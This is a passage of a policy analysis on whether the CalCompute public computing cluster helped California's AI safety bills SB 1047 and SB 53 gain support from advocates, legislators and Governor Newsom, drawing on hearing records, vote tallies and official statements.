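EFF supported the cluster on the condition that the state fund it fully and keep it independent of the companies it was supposed to compete with. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, had a similar concern and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, recommended limits on private donors and a preference for public money. SB 53 includes neither the limits nor the preference.

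The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) still listed EFF as "support if amended" in June 2024. The following spring, SB 53 came close to what EFF had requested, with CalCompute and whistleblower protections but no requirement to test models. EFF was not among the supporters listed for the April 2025 hearing, and it did not sign the sponsors' coalition letter that August. It may have had other priorities, but neither the list nor the letter suggests that CalCompute turned its conditional support into an endorsement.

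Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, moved from "support if amended" on SB 1047 to support for SB 53. CalCompute alone cannot explain the change, because it was in both bills. The removal of the developer rules is a likelier reason, although the group may also have liked the cluster.

There is better evidence that CalCompute helped keep Economic Security California Action as a sponsor. The group had another reason to support Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required cloud companies and developers of the largest models to publish prices and avoid price discrimination. SB 53 contained no pricing rules, but the group sponsored it anyway, and CalCompute was the part of the bill that most directly served the group's interest in competition. When the Assembly passed SB 53, the group described CalCompute before the safety rules in its statement, *California Assembly Passes SB 53,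 A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), and urged Newsom to "make CalCompute a reality".

The sponsors also took up one another's arguments. By June 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was praising SB 1047 for helping academics and startups compete. When Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action described the result on economicsecurity.us as the end of a multi-year campaign for AI safety. The alliance probably gave the bills more advocates than a safety bill alone would have had. But Economic Security California Action had been a sponsor from the start, so CalCompute did not win over an opponent or a neutral group in this case.

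Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, praised the inclusion of CalCompute in SB 1047 but opposed the bill. Its main objection was that the rules favoured the largest existing models and would discourage new ones. The bill still contained the original plan to build a cluster at the time, so even the stronger version of CalCompute did not win the group's support.

It is less certain that CalCompute helped win union support. The Service Employees International Union's state council backed SB 1047 before lawmakers added labour provisions to the CalCompute section, so those provisions cannot explain its initial support. The California Federation of Labor Unions signed the coalition letter for SB 53 in August 2025, when the plan already reserved a role for labour representatives, but the letter promoted the cluster as a benefit to academics and startups and did not mention that role.

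The people CalCompute was meant to serve did not unite in support of SB 1047. Chapman University was the only university registered in support in June 2024, and the University of California, a possible host, was not listed on either side. Several startups supported the bill. But at the April hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce cited the startup culture of the Bay Area and Los Angeles in opposing it, and said that many of the members it had heard from were small businesses. These businesses may have cared less about the prospect of computing time some years later than about the possible cost of new rules.

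### Votes in the Legislature

Senators' remarks at the April 2024 hearing give some direct evidence of their thinking. Bob Archuleta asked whether developers would take security seriously enough. Bill Dodd, the committee's chair, praised the amendments and said guardrails were needed. Scott Wilk, the vice chair, said he had abstained in the judiciary committee because he found the subject difficult. He had since read more about AI and said he would now vote yes because he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation".

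None of the three mentioned CalCompute in the discussion of the bill. Wilk's explanation is especially hard to square with the idea that the cluster won votes, because the safety rules persuaded him even though he thought they might hamper innovation somewhat. One hearing cannot show how the whole Legislature reasoned, and senators may have had reasons they did not give in public. Still, a popular local project might have come up at such a hearing.

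SB 1047 later lost some support in the Senate. It passed 32 to 1 in May, when it directed a state department to have a cluster built. In August, after lawmakers had replaced construction with planning, the Senate accepted the final bill 30 to 9. The change to the cluster could explain the added opposition, but lawmakers had also changed the safety rules, and the campaign against the bill had grown. Eight members of California's congressional delegation had written to Newsom with objections, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a joint letter from the bill's opponents.

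The changes to SB 53 look more like an experiment because the bill began without most of the duties that industry disliked.

| Version | CalCompute | Main rules for developers | Position of major industry groups | Votes or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | State department to get a cluster built | Safety testing and shutdown capability | Opposed | Senate, 32–1 |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Consortium to write a plan | Safety protocols, audits and shutdown capability | Opposed | Assembly, 48–16; Senate, 30–9; vetoed |
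| SB 53, April 2025 | Same | Whistleblower protections | No timely opposition received | Senate committee, 13–0 |
| SB 53, August 2025 | Same | Published safety plans, incident reports and later audits | Opposed | Assembly committees had voted 12–0 and 10–0 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Same | Lighter reporting duties, no required audits | Opposed, or opposed unless amended | Signed |

In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to SB 53, and another Senate committee had passed it 13 to 0. Amendments then added the bill's duties for developers, and by August 20 the Assembly Appropriations Committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress as opponents. According to a September Assembly floor analysis, Chamber of Progress wrote that it opposed SB 53 "based on its recent amendments".

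This sequence is good evidence that the duties caused the opposition. Chamber of Progress complained about a vague definition of catastrophic risk, a threshold based on the cost of computing, and the work of preparing detailed safety plans. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association objected to the revenue threshold, the penalties and the handling of trade secrets. None of the objections quoted in the floor analyses concern CalCompute.

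But CalCompute was in every version, so the sequence doesn't show what effect it had. Testing that would require two bills with the same developer duties, only one of which included CalCompute. The lack of opposition in April could mean that people liked the cluster, were indifferent to it, or saw little to object to in a study that depended on future funding. The whistleblower rules were also fairly mild. There may also have been late objections, since the committee referred only to "timely" opposition.

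The committee votes don't settle the question either, because every SB 53 vote in the table was unanimous. CalCompute might have reassured a member who would otherwise have voted no, but the totals can't show that. No member of the Assembly's two policy committees was recorded voting against the bill, even though industry groups opposed it.

A state can enact a frontier AI law without including a public computing cluster, as New York did. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of the most powerful models. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

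CalCompute may still have made a difference in California. New York was already paying for Empire AI, so supporters of the RAISE Act had less reason to promise a new cluster. Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, where the industry has more at stake. Hochul also made her decision after Newsom had signed SB 53, which gave her a model to follow and made her less likely to be accused of acting alone. The comparison with New York therefore shows only that a compute plan is not always necessary.

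### Newsom's veto and signature

CalCompute cannot by itself explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, because both bills contained almost the same plan for it. It could still have helped SB 53 if Newsom had been undecided and wanted a bill that supported innovation, but his official messages give no sign of this.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom described the bill as a set of safeguards overseen by a new state board and did not mention the cluster. He objected to rules based on model size, warned that smaller models could be equally dangerous, and wanted a policy based on more evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed with Wiener, though, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

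Newsom also warned that the bill might restrict innovation that served the public good. A public cluster for researchers was an obvious counterargument, but he did not acknowledge it, which suggests that CalCompute had little influence on that decision.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) does not mention the cluster either. In it, he emphasised the state's ability to monitor serious incidents, the expert report he had requested after the veto, and the need to fit state rules with any future federal standards. With the report, he could answer his earlier complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

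CalCompute does appear in the press release his office issued that day, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The release groups the law's contents under five headings: transparency, innovation, safety, accountability and responsiveness. The only item under innovation is the consortium, which the release mistakenly calls CalCompute (the cluster's name). The other headings cover published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and penalties, and annual recommendations for updating the law.

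The CalCompute plan helped Newsom's office present SB 53 as a law that supports innovation while protecting the public. Without the consortium, the office's press release would have had no specific programme to list under innovation. This is the best evidence that CalCompute helped the bill with the governor. But press releases are written to present decisions favourably, so the plan may have been useful in the announcement without affecting the decision to sign.

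The lighter rules are a much stronger explanation for Newsom's signature than CalCompute. The final Assembly floor analysis lists 13 recent changes to SB 53. Lawmakers removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of the changes concerned CalCompute, which suggests it was not a major subject in the final negotiations.

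Support from AI companies may also have made the bill safer for Newsom to sign. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill. The part of its letter quoted in the analysis does not mention CalCompute. After the signing, Meta called the law a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. This came too late to influence Newsom's decision, but it fits the view that at least some large developers found the final rules acceptable.

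### A cheap concession or a foothold

CalCompute may have been meant to make the bills more attractive, since supporters could promise researchers and startups a public cluster without the state having to pay for one. In August 2024, soon after lawmakers dropped the original plan, eight groups opposed to SB 1047, including Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, complained in a letter to Newsom that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never be built.

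Their description was slightly inaccurate, since the consortium would plan how to build the cluster, not decide whether to build it. These groups also wanted Newsom to veto the bill, and Chamber of Progress had opposed it even when it included the stronger plan, so restoring that plan probably would not have changed their position. But they were right that the bill no longer required anyone to build a cluster. When lawmakers weakened CalCompute, they gave opponents a reason to say that the bill offered nothing to offset its burdens.

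SB 53's supporters presented CalCompute's lack of funding as an advantage. In their August 2025 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the sponsors and their allies argued that the CalCompute provisions would "not cause additional state cost" because they depended on a later appropriation. They also said the bill would get CalCompute started, and compared it to New York's cluster, which already had state funding. The committee's staff nevertheless included GovOps's $2.5 million estimate for the consortium in their analysis.

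Both parts of the supporters' argument can be true only if the Legislature provides the money later. Until then, a bill can gain whatever goodwill the promise of a cluster brings while avoiding most objections to its cost. This can mislead people about what they have won. In the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), Olle said that Californians now had "an investment in the computing power" needed for AI that served the public, although the law had not invested anything.

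Supporters can reply that a new programme often needs more than one bill, and that an unfunded statute gives them something to build on. SB 53 names a responsible agency, sets the consortium's membership and lists what its report must cover. With those details settled, campaigners can ask for a specific sum to carry out an existing law, which is simpler than asking for a new programme and its funding together.

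Two groups are already using the statute to support their claim that they are helping the state finish something it started. The UC CalCompute Coalition is lobbying for the appropriation that SB 53 requires, and a private group called CalCompute presents its unofficial report as the one the law calls for.

So far, though, this work has produced a campaign but apparently no state money. A statute can also reduce pressure on lawmakers, who can cite it to show they have dealt with the problem. Some of the advantage comes from having a detailed proposal, whether or not it is law. SB 1047's CalCompute section never took effect, but Wiener could reuse nearly all of its wording in SB 53 the following year.

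The 2027–28 budget will be the next substantial test of the foothold argument. If lawmakers fund the consortium, supporters will have a good case that the unfunded law was worth passing. If the budget leaves it out again, opponents' August 2024 warning will have held true for almost three years.
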